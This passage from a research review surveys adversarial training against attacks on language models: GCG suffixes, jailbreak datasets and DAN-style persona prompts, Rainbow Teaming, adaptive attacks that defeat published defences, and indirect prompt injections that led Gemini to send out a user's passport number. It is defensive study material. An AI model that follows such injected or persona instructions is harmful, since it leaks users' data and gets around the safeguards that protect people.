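Without adversarial training, size helped on most tasks, but not reliably. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength. In their 2024 preview, Howe and colleagues found that a different random seed, or a slightly earlier checkpoint from pretraining, could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. Each Pythia size had only one pretraining run, so an odd result at one size may be due to chance.

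### The training loop

Adversarial training starts from the finished classifier and proceeds in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training texts by adding ten-token suffixes, and put the results in a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from 20,000 clean texts. The pool supplies 200 of them in the first round and 800 from the fourth round on.
3. Train the model to give the correct label for all 1,000.

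Once the pool holds more than 800 examples, the sampling favours recent attacks and those with a high loss. The attacks also get stronger during training, from 8 GCG iterations to 64, because a model soon learns to resist a weak attack of fixed strength.

On Spam, a 12-iteration GCG attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the original models. After only five rounds of adversarial training, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time at every size and at most 1% of the time against the three largest models. Accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved under GCG training, so the models did not become robust by getting worse at the task.

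Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute. Each round takes about twelve times as much compute for a model with 12 billion parameters as for one with 1 billion, so the larger model would have to reach the same robustness in a twelfth of the rounds to use no more compute overall. Needing fewer examples would still be valuable if people had to write the attacks by hand, since writing them would then be the main expense.

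Comparing models at the same round is somewhat unfair because their training schedules differ. The smallest Pythia trains for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks used in training increase from 8 to 64 iterations over each model's schedule. By round 5, the largest model is training on 64-iteration attacks, while the smallest is training on attacks of about 13 iterations. Some of the large models' advantage at a given round could come from having trained on stronger attacks.

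### Five tests on unseen attacks

| Training attack | Test attack | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | All sizes improve at a similar rate |
| GCG | BEAST | No advantage for larger models |
| RandomToken | GCG | Smaller models gain more |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Larger models gain more, except on the easiest task |
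| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No size improves reliably |

The first test changes only the strength of the attack's search. Adversarial training that used less than 2% of a model's pretraining compute lowered the success rate of 128-iteration GCG from 95% to 2%. Larger Pythia models were more robust than smaller ones throughout training, but they started out more robust and did not improve faster. The Qwen2.5 models initially differed less by size.

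BEAST samples its suffix from a language model, so the suffix can look more natural than GCG's. Howe and colleagues checked this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. They added BEAST suffixes to 21 texts for Qwen2.5. The average perplexity rose in 9 of them, and the highest perplexity of any ten-token stretch rose in only 2. GCG training still protected against BEAST, which suggests that the models learned to resist more than gibberish suffixes. But BEAST was the weaker attack, partly because the target classifiers can't generate text, so it had to sample from a small separate model (the smallest Pythia or Qwen2.5).

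Only the RandomToken result reversed between versions of the study, from favouring larger models to favouring smaller ones. The preview reported protection in models above about 100 million parameters and suggested that these models had learned an abstract rule, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious.

Differences between the two experiments may explain the reversal. The preview tested its models with 10 iterations of GCG, while the full study used 128, so the larger models may have learned a defence that works only against a weak search. The full study also trained its smallest model on RandomToken for 250 rounds and its largest for 5. Neither version supports relying on RandomToken training, since GCG's success rate fell below 50% for only one model across two tasks in the 2024 results.

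The fourth test, which moves the attack string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through, gives the best evidence that size helps. A model that had only learned to ignore the last ten tokens would fail it. In the 2024 results, larger models kept improving against the moved string, while the smallest Spam model stopped improving and the smallest IMDB model got worse.

The model size needed for robustness to the moved string seems to depend on the task. On Spam, even the smallest Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters, became robust, as did Pythia models of about that size. On Harmless, which is much harder, the same Qwen2.5 did not. Robustness may therefore depend on how well a model can do the task, and parameter count may be only a rough guide to that.

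No model size did well when the string was at the start of the text, but that test used a single random seed. The poor results may be because the models process text from left to right. A string 90% of the way through affects only how the model represents the last tenth of the text, but a string at the start can affect how it represents every word after it. Suffix training doesn't prepare the model for that. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation.

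### Whether larger models generalise better

The 2024 version's abstract says larger adversarially trained models generalise "faster and better" to modified attacks. The 2025 abstract doesn't repeat this claim, and the five tests only partly support it.

Larger models often have a lower attack success rate after adversarial training, so they are more robust in the first of the two senses described at the start. But in the test with more GCG iterations, most of their advantage existed before training. Only the fourth test suggests that size increases the share of robustness that carries over, and the benefit in that test depends on the task.

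The results better support the narrower claim that, on harder tasks, a model needs to be large enough before training on suffixes protects it against the same kind of string placed a little earlier in the text. All five tests insert a short string into an otherwise unchanged text. None uses an attack that rewrites the message, as PAIR does with a harmful request.

### The cost of attack and defence

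A model can become more robust every year and still become easier to break if attackers' compute grows faster than the compute an attack requires. Howe and colleagues therefore plotted the compute an attacker using GCG needs to reach a 2% success rate on a single input against the compute the defender has used so far on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic and show compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute.

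A straight line on such a plot means that the attacker's cost A and the defender's cost D follow

$$A = c\,D^{\,s}$$

where s is the slope of the line and c sets its height. If s is 1, a defender who spends ten times as much makes the attack ten times as expensive. If s is 0.5, the attack becomes only about 3.2 times as expensive, and an attacker whose budget also grows tenfold comes out ahead.

The slopes were below 1 for all the models studied, so attackers gain when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. The 2024 version, which used a 5% attack success rate instead of 2%, found rough parity between attackers and defenders for smaller models on Spam.

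Attacks also take far less compute than adversarial training in absolute terms. Running a model on a text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and computing gradients takes about four more. Pythia's pretraining on 300 billion tokens therefore took about 1.8 × 10¹² operations per parameter. Each GCG iteration computes one gradient and tries 128 candidate suffixes. For a 500-token email, 128 iterations take about 1.7 × 10⁷ operations per parameter, or roughly one part in 100,000 of pretraining. Adversarial training that uses 0.5% of pretraining compute takes more than 500 times as much compute as this attack. The number of parameters cancels out, so this ratio is the same at every Pythia size.

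The defence may still be worthwhile, because a developer trains the model once, while an attacker using GCG has to run the attack again for each new input. Howe and colleagues also point out that making an attack 100 times as expensive matters very differently when it originally costs one cent than when it costs $10,000. The slopes show how the balance between attacker and defender shifts as spending grows, but not which side can afford to continue.

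The slopes are lower under a new threat model, because the defender trains against one attack and the attacker uses another. Suppose that after ten times as much training on suffixes, a suffix attack needs five times as much compute, but an attack in the middle of the text needs only twice as much. The slope is about 0.7 for the first attack and 0.3 for the second, and a sensible attacker will use the second. If a small model has stopped improving against the attack in the middle of the text, its slope is zero, so further suffix training uses more of the defender's compute without increasing the compute the attacker needs.

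The 2025 version nevertheless suggests that larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. The argument depends on both the height and the slope of the lines. Larger models gain more from their first round of training, so attacking them takes a larger share of pretraining compute. A defender who enlarges the model and also trains it for longer can move to a higher line, rather than only along the old one.

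This forecast is an extrapolation, and it partly conflicts with the 2024 results, in which size had little effect on the slope for IMDB and may have lowered it for Spam. It also assumes that attackers will keep using GCG. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the compute needed to break language models and found that, on a base model without safety training, GCG needed 6.4 times as much as another attack, JailBroken, to reach a 50% success rate. Safety training widened the gap. A defence that only increases the compute needed for GCG may therefore barely raise the minimum compute an attacker needs.

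### Model size and jailbreaks

Howe and colleagues also attacked chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful questions, but they adversarially trained only classifiers. They expect the results to be relevant to chatbots, if only because a developer can use a classifier to filter a chatbot's replies. The classifier results don't establish whether chatbots themselves follow the same pattern, and most available comparisons use models with ordinary safety training.

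In those comparisons, the effect of size depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* found that going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG but left models nearly as vulnerable to JailBroken. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that larger models were better at refusing direct harmful requests, but not at resisting readable jailbreaks. Attack success rose with size for AutoDAN (a correlation of 0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (0.50), and was up to 20% higher against larger models than against smaller ones. The paper attributes this to larger models' better instruction following and reasoning, which also help them understand cleverly worded attacks.

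This would help explain why results on classifiers might not carry over to chatbots. A spam filter that interprets its input more accurately should be less affected by ten stray tokens. The same ability can make a chatbot more susceptible to an elaborate false context, because that attack works through the meaning of the prompt.

Two other studies found no consistent benefit from size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that size did not predict robustness. The models came from five developers, so differences in safety training could easily have hidden an effect of size. The ranking of models also changed depending on how success was judged.

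Howe and colleagues had expected their findings to extend to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of one reward model. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally more robust than the 1-billion and 8-billion versions, and attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as size increased. As far as the paper could establish, none of the three had been adversarially trained, so the comparison tests only the effect of size without such training.

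### Adversarially trained chatbots

The closest thing to a size comparison for adversarially trained chatbots comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender:

1. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it. A harmful request should look more innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
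2. The defender replies without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate model judges the exchange. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues prove that in an idealised version of this game, where a refusal earns a reward of zero, the defender replies safely to every prompt at equilibrium. Equilibrium means that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still led to a harmful reply, the attacker would switch to that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing it. The guarantee covers unseen attacks too, but "safe" means safe according to the model that judges the replies, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach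 in practice.

The average relative improvement in safety was 33.4% for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, 39.5% with 7 billion and 44.7% with 14 billion. This rise within one model family is some evidence that larger chatbots gain more from adversarial training. But relative improvement depends heavily on how vulnerable each model was before the training. If attacks had initially succeeded 60% of the time against the smallest model and 30% against the largest, these improvements would lower the rates by about 20 and 13 percentage points, a larger absolute gain for the smaller model.

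The method changes the attacker's size along with the defender's, so a model with 14 billion parameters trains against attacks written by a model of the same size. Those attacks may be more varied or more convincing than a smaller model's. The larger models' gains could therefore come from better training attacks, from learning more from each attack, or from both. Training every size on attacks from the same attacker would separate the two effects.

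*MixAT* covers four models from three families: Zephyr with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 billion, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. Only the Qwen2.5 models allow a comparison within one family, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Most of the method's design choices were made on Zephyr, which could give that model an advantage unrelated to size.

No published study appears to have trained chatbots of many sizes from one family against a fixed set of attacks and then tested each on several unseen jailbreaks, as Howe and colleagues did with classifiers. Such a study would need to report relative transfer and over-refusal at every size.

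*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on safety and scale more broadly. The known scaling laws for jailbreaks relate attack success to the attacker's effort, such as the number of attempts, not to model size. Most of the related studies it reviews use two to five model sizes or mix model families, many stop at 70 billion parameters, and they define safety in different ways, which makes it hard to combine their results into one trend.

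## Does a wider variety of training attacks protect against new jailbreaks?

For image classifiers, a second training attack helped most when it covered a weakness the first had missed. Chatbot developers have many more attacks to choose from, because users and researchers keep inventing jailbreaks and a language model can rewrite each one in many ways. Developers hope a chatbot trained on enough of these attacks will also refuse jailbreaks nobody has written yet.

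### Examples, styles and techniques

A training set can vary in the number of examples, the number of attack styles used to produce them (such as PAIR or a cipher), and the number of underlying techniques (such as placing a request in a fictional scene). Two styles can share a technique, and one prompt can combine several techniques. Adding a style usually adds examples and techniques too, so an improvement could come from any of the three.

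*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and then check whether it is safe. Adding prompts from PAIR and two other attacks to the original 63,000 training examples made the model more resistant to TAP and ReNeLLM, which were not in the training data. But the improvement may not be due to variety, because the additions also made the training set larger and TAP is closely related to PAIR. The kind of reply the model learns to give can also matter more than the number of examples. Training on the original 63,000 examples, which use the answer-then-check format, gave better protection than training on 262,000 examples from similar sources without it.

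*TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of variety separately from that of quantity by disguising the same harmful requests in different ways. One training set put them all in the past tense, another used only ReNeLLM, which rewords and restructures requests, and a third used a mixture of six methods. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on each set. An attack counts as successful only if the judge gives the reply the highest harm score, 5 out of 5. DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts typically tell a chatbot to play a character without rules.

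| Training prompts | AdvBench requests with a persona | StrongREJECT | DAN | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 25% | 49% | 45% |
| Past tense only | 49% | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| ReNeLLM only | 36% | 18% | 26% | 24% |
| Mixture of six | 9% | 9% | 20% | 19% |

The mixture gives the best protection on all four tests. Its biggest advantage is on the persona prompts, but it included a persona method, so that attack style was not new to the model. On DAN and JailbreakV, which come from other researchers, the better single method provides about four fifths of the mixture's gain.

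The mixture may also have contained stronger attacks than the other two sets. Wu and colleagues kept a disguised request in the mixture only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B's defences, and they describe no such filter for the other sets. The experiment supports training on varied attacks, but part of the benefit could come from training on stronger ones.

### Techniques collected from users

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way to collect techniques from people who, without instruction from researchers, tried to get around a chatbot's rules. Starting with 35 techniques found by hand, GPT-4 labelled the techniques used in 16,854 harmful prompts from public chat logs. It found 105,438 uses (about six per prompt on average), which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters of similar techniques.

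WildJailbreak is a training dataset with 82,728 jailbreaks, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen techniques. It also contains 78,706 harmless prompts written in the same style as the jailbreaks, 50,050 direct harmful requests, and 50,050 harmless questions that resemble those requests.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on a mix of 200,000 of these examples and 300,000 ordinary instructions. They also trained versions on only some types of safety data. The first three result columns give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

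| Safety data | Direct harmful requests | Held-out WildJailbreak prompts | DAN prompts | Harmless prompts in jailbreak style refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

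Training on all four types lowered the success rate by 69.3 points on held-out prompts from the same generator and by 52.0 points on DAN prompts, for a relative transfer of 0.75. However, DAN prompts are partly familiar, because people wrote them to share with other users and the chat logs probably contain similar prompts.

The harmless lookalikes affected transfer as well as over-refusal. Without them, the model refused 99% of held-out jailbreaks, but relative transfer to DAN was only 0.31, compared with 0.73 when training included them. This is probably because the model trained without them, like R2D2, had partly learned to refuse a style of writing. When harmless training prompts share that style, the model has to learn to detect the harmful request itself, which a DAN prompt also contains.

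More data also helped. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 ordinary ones improved safety substantially, but it took up to 60,000 safety examples to exceed 95% on a combined score for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Each added jailbreak used a new random mix of techniques, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

Training on more attack techniques does not always protect a model better than training on fewer. Wu and colleagues compared training sets of 3,000 prompts each, including their own mixture of six attack methods and WildBreak, a dataset built by mining and combining techniques, much as in WildTeaming. Training on the six-method mixture led to a lower attack success rate than training on WildBreak on HarmBench (2% vs. 9%), but a slightly higher one on StrongREJECT (9% vs. 7%) and on a set of Chinese questions (8% vs.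 6%).

### Automated search for varied attacks

In *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), a search program fills a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles with one prompt per cell. Each of its 2,000 rounds works as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt from the grid and a different cell to fill.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's harm and style.
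3. The target chatbot answers the new prompt, and a judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced. The prompt with the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

The grid makes the search cover many combinations instead of repeatedly varying one successful prompt. Reusing old prompts helps because an attack that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another.

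Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat. They trained the model to refuse the 1,200 prompts from twelve of the grids and tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The success rate of PAIR, which was not in the training data, fell from 14% to 0% on another set of harmful requests. The model's scores on general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed.

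Samvelyan and colleagues then reran the search against the trained model, using the same grid, ten attack styles and language model to write the prompts, and 39% of the new prompts succeeded. The held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, so they tested whether the trained model could refuse attacks built for the old one. They couldn't measure how easily the search would find new weaknesses.

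### Random splits and splits by date

A random split of one attack collection has a similar problem, because prompts in the training and test sets often share a template. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 templates, each combined with many different harmful requests. A random split would put prompts from almost every template in both sets, so a detector could score well by memorising templates.

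Holding out whole datasets removes much of this overlap. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, leaving out each dataset in turn, training on the others, and testing on the one left out. A classifier that has learned the wording or formatting of particular datasets should lose accuracy on this test, but could still do well on a random split. However, different datasets can still contain the same published jailbreak.

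Splitting attacks by date makes a test closer to the conditions a developer faces. The model trains on attacks known before a certain date and is tested on later ones, when attackers have had time to drop methods that stopped working and invent others. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% initially to 5.5% over the next nine months.

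The decline is fairly gentle, but the later months also included old jailbreaks that were still popular. If half the later prompts used familiar templates and the detector caught all of those, it would have missed 11% of the new ones. Piet and colleagues also left out optimised strings and multi-turn conversations, and assumed that attackers did not design their prompts to evade the detector.

Date splits can also leak information through the base model's pretraining data. The detector was fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, which was released in 2024, while the jailbreaks all date from 2023. The pretraining data may have included text about some of the "future" attacks. A strict test would need a base model whose training data ended before the test attacks appeared.

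### New attacks as combinations of old skills

Training on a wider variety of attacks should help most if new jailbreaks mainly reuse old ideas. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that most new jailbreaks recombine "adversarial skills" from earlier attacks. They used an automated pipeline to extract these skills from the attacks in 32 papers published over two years and compress them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills. Language models wrote a readable description of each basic skill.

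The dictionary is sparse, which means that each attack should need only a few of its entries. In the general form of this technique, a list of numbers v represents the thing to be explained, and each dictionary entry is another such list, d:

$$v\approx\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k d_k,\qquad \text{with only a few } a_k\neq 0$$

K is the number of entries, and each weight a is how much of its entry the explanation uses. An attack that puts a request in a story and also writes it in code might need two entries, with zero weight on the others.

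Dabas and colleagues found that a few earlier skills could explain unseen attacks well, and that the explanations improved steadily as the dictionary covered more skills. Some of this improvement would be expected with any kind of text. If an explanation can use five entries, the best five can't get worse as the dictionary grows, because the old entries are still available. The hypothesis would have stronger support if a small dictionary of early skills explained later jailbreaks much better than it explained ordinary prompts.

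Dabas and colleagues' training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), uses varied combinations of basic skills instead of complete past attacks. They report that it substantially improves robustness to unseen attacks, including those spread over several turns of conversation, while keeping over-refusal low. They conclude that covering more skills, not just adding more data, is key to defending against new attacks.

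Compressing attack techniques into a smaller set of skills makes it easier to train on their combinations. WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters of techniques form about 16 million possible pairs. Its 82,728 harmful jailbreaks use at most seven techniques each, so they can contain at most 11% of those pairs. A dictionary of 100 skills would form 4,950 pairs, and a training set of ordinary size could cover each of them many times. Combinations of three or more skills would still outnumber the examples, so the model would have to generalise to most of them.

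### Describing an attack and stopping it

A dictionary may describe a new attack accurately without helping a model refuse it, because the description can leave out the details that make the attack work. "Writes the request in code" fits many codes, and a model that has learned to recognise harmful requests in one may not recognise them in another. "Adds an optimised string of tokens" fits every GCG attack, whatever the string.

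Resisting each skill separately also doesn't guarantee resistance to the combination, as mixed attacks on image classifiers showed. ASCoT addresses this by training on combinations, and its results on unseen attacks are better evidence of protection than the dictionary's ability to describe those attacks. But the results concern published jailbreaks, which may resemble each other more than they resemble those of attackers who keep their methods secret, because researchers build on one another's papers.

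### Expanding a few observed attacks into many

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) update their defence after a new attack appears, as in continual training for image classifiers, rather than trying to anticipate new techniques. They use a language model to write many similar attacks for training, a step they call jailbreak proliferation.

Peng and colleagues tested their defense on six attack strategies, including rewording, ciphers and gradual escalation over several turns. The defender saw one successful example of each. Llama-3.1-70B then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write other harmful requests in the example's style. They used these attempts, along with harmless prompts, to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion parameters that screens prompts before they reach the chatbot.

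Averaged over three chatbots, this reduced the success rate of the six strategies by 99.6%. It also reduced the success rate of altered versions, such as those with a different code or an extra instruction, by 93.6%. The screening model refused harmless prompts only slightly more often.

The observed versions kept 0.4% of their original success rate and the altered ones kept 6.4%, which is 16 times as much. A short description of each strategy would hardly change between versions, so an attack's success can depend heavily on details that the description leaves out. Peng and colleagues did not withhold any whole strategy from the defender, so even the altered versions used strategies that it had seen.

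In another experiment, they tested the effect of the number of different examples by varying the copying attempts per strategy from 0 to 1,000, repeating examples to keep the training set the same size. The average attack success rate, across observed and altered versions, fell from 12% with no new examples to about 1.3% with the most. The number of strategies stayed at six, so adding different examples of known attacks can help a great deal even without a new attack style. The number of examples can therefore matter as well as the skills that Dabas and colleagues emphasize.

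Peng and colleagues think rapid response is less suitable when a single harmful reply could do serious damage. They also warn that attackers who know about the method might design attacks to exploit it.

Piet and colleagues later found that a detector could keep up with gradual changes in jailbreaks without new human labels, by labelling the latest prompts itself each week and retraining on those labels. At a setting that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, this reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, as good a result as retraining on correct labels. But a detector that fails to recognise a completely new technique will label it harmless and then retrain on that wrong label.

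For such cases, they built a monitor that looks for the effect of a jailbreak instead of its wording. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the chatbot answers those too. At a setting that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. However, the monitor was better at catching GCG and AutoDAN attacks, which neither method had trained on. The jailbreaks it catches could serve as the first examples that rapid response needs.

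### Variety and model size

Few of these experiments compare model sizes. WildTeaming's full dataset protected a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 slightly better than a 7-billion-parameter one. Held-out WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 1.5% of the time against the larger model and 1.7% against the smaller one. For DAN prompts, the rates were 10.7% and 14.0%. The larger model also refused six of 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, and the smaller one refused four. The results don't include a 13-billion-parameter model trained without the safety data, so it is unclear how much of the difference on DAN prompts came from training.

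*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) covers a wider range of model sizes, with Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 at 7 and 72 billion. All its tests use topics and attack styles absent from training. More training examples led to safer models, and the full training set generally lowered attack success rates by 10% to 30%. This figure is for all four models together, so it doesn't show whether the larger ones gained more.

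Rainbow Teaming's search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Llama-2-chat at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Size therefore gave little protection before the additional fine-tuning, which Samvelyan and colleagues did only on the smallest model. Peng and colleagues kept the screening model at 8 billion parameters and varied the model that generates the extra attacks from 8 to 405 billion. Using the strongest generator lowered the attack success rate by about 40% compared with the weakest, though the improvement was not steady. A larger model can thus help a defence by producing better training data, without any increase in the size of the defended model.

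To find out whether larger models benefit more from variety, researchers would need to train a small and a large model from the same family, each once on a narrow set of attacks and once on a varied set with the same number of examples. If the varied set improved the larger model's resistance to attacks published later more than it improved the smaller model's, that would be evidence that size and variety reinforce each other.

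## Attackers who adapt to the finished defence

A held-out test uses attacks that the defender did not train on, but those attacks all existed before the test began. A real attacker can study the finished defence and search for whatever works against it. Results on a fixed list therefore overestimate robustness, or at best get it right. If f is the defended model, s(a, f) is the success rate of attack a, H is the held-out list and A is everything the attacker could try, then

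$$\max_{a\in H} s(a,f)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A} s(a,f)$$

because H is only part of A. The gap can be large, as it was when the Rainbow Teaming search ran again on the retrained chatbot.

An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the particular defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) ran such attacks on 12 published language-model defences of many kinds. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts, where the original papers had reported rates near zero. Even an adaptive test gives only an upper estimate of a defence's robustness, because another attacker may find a stronger attack.

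### Go programs trained against known opponents

An earlier team trained an adversary, a program trained only to beat one particular opponent, that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary plays so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo has this weakness even though Go ought to suit adversarial training. The best programs play far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and resisting an attack doesn't conflict with playing well.

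KataGo's developer responded by starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its training games from positions of this kind. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against it and two other defences. These adversaries could query the defended network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients.

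The table shows how often the newly trained adversaries won. "Visits" measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and more search makes it stronger. The last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Defence | Adversary's wins, 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins, 65,536 visits | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 97% | n/a | 10% |
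| Known positions, to May 2023 | 47% | n/a | 13% |
| Known positions, to December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Known positions, to May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | n/a | 78% | 467% |

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained a new adversary and retrained KataGo to beat it. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against, but 59% against the next adversary. It also became weaker at ordinary Go, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. The researchers used the vision transformer, which had no adversarial training, to test whether KataGo's convolutional design caused the weakness. Training the transformer's adversary took more compute than training the transformer, mainly because the adversary started from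 the original one, which had taken a lot of compute to train.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring. People can defend against these variations about equally easily, but the retrained programs could not. So robustness to one attack did not carry over even to others of the same kind, in a program whose average play was superhuman. The adversaries were also much smaller than the KataGo networks they played, with 6 blocks of layers compared with 18 to 60.

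*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which reported the 47% result, suggested that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Over the following year, KataGo's adversarial training grew from five months to about seventeen, but the best new adversary's win rate rose to 75%. Training on a larger share of adversarial games might still work better.

Adapting an existing attack also took little compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 program took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those went into the earlier adversary it started from. The remaining 293 GPU-days are about 0.7% of what KataGo's training took. Defending against a known adversary takes little compute too. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding varied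 attacks could eventually make full protection possible.

### Gemini and instructions hidden in data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an assistant will read, such as a user's email, hoping the assistant will follow them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions. Automated attacks produced many thousands of successful injections, and the model learned to continue with the user's task instead. The training covered an email tool but left out a calendar tool.

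The first test used a fixed set of 1,799 prompts optimised against the previous model, Gemini 2.0, and involved tools that were absent from the adversarial training. The prompts succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then ran three attack methods from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The attackers saw the model's outputs and, in some cases, their probabilities. An attack succeeded if it made the model send out the user's passport number.

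| Attack method | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The success rate of TAP, the attack an attacker would choose, fell by 46 percentage points with the email tool but only 5 with the calendar. The average success rate fell by 47 points for both tools, so it doesn't show how little protection against TAP carried over to the calendar. TAP needed 2,160 queries for each tool against Gemini 2.5, fewer than against Gemini 2.0. Creating a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

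The fixed and adaptive results aren't strictly comparable, because the 18% pools many injections across five tools, while each adaptive figure is for the best injection that one method found for one tool. An attacker would also use the best injection they found, so the adaptive figures are closer to the risk a user faces.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that 2.5's greater capability made it more susceptible to TAP and Actor Critic, which generate readable instructions. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and found that robustness did not improve along with general ability. Better instruction following sometimes made a model easier to attack.

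Adversarial training caused no noticeable loss of other abilities. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public chatbot leaderboard, although that would not reveal a small loss. But a much simpler defence worked better in the calendar test. Adding a warning to Gemini 2.0's prompt held TAP's success rate to 10.8%, and adding it to Gemini 2.5's prompt held the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning may stop users from sharing data when they want to, and Shi and colleagues think it probably overfits to simple attacks like those in their tests. They recommend adversarial training as one layer of defence among several. All three attack methods were also used to create the training data, so the results don't measure protection against unfamiliar methods.

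Their tests of eight other defences show that attackers should try fixed attacks as well as adaptive ones. Each defence faced three attack methods, and the adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 cases. The fixed version did better in the other eight cases, where something like gradient masking may have misled the adaptive attack's search.

### Constitutional Classifiers

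Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen a chatbot's conversations and leave the chatbot itself unchanged. A language model writes their training examples, both harmful and harmless, from a list of rules called a constitution. It also rewrites many of the examples in the style of known jailbreaks, which amounts to adversarial training of the classifiers.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attackers knew the system's design and were told which answers had passed. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break it. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail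 an unprotected model gave. But the prototype they attacked also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

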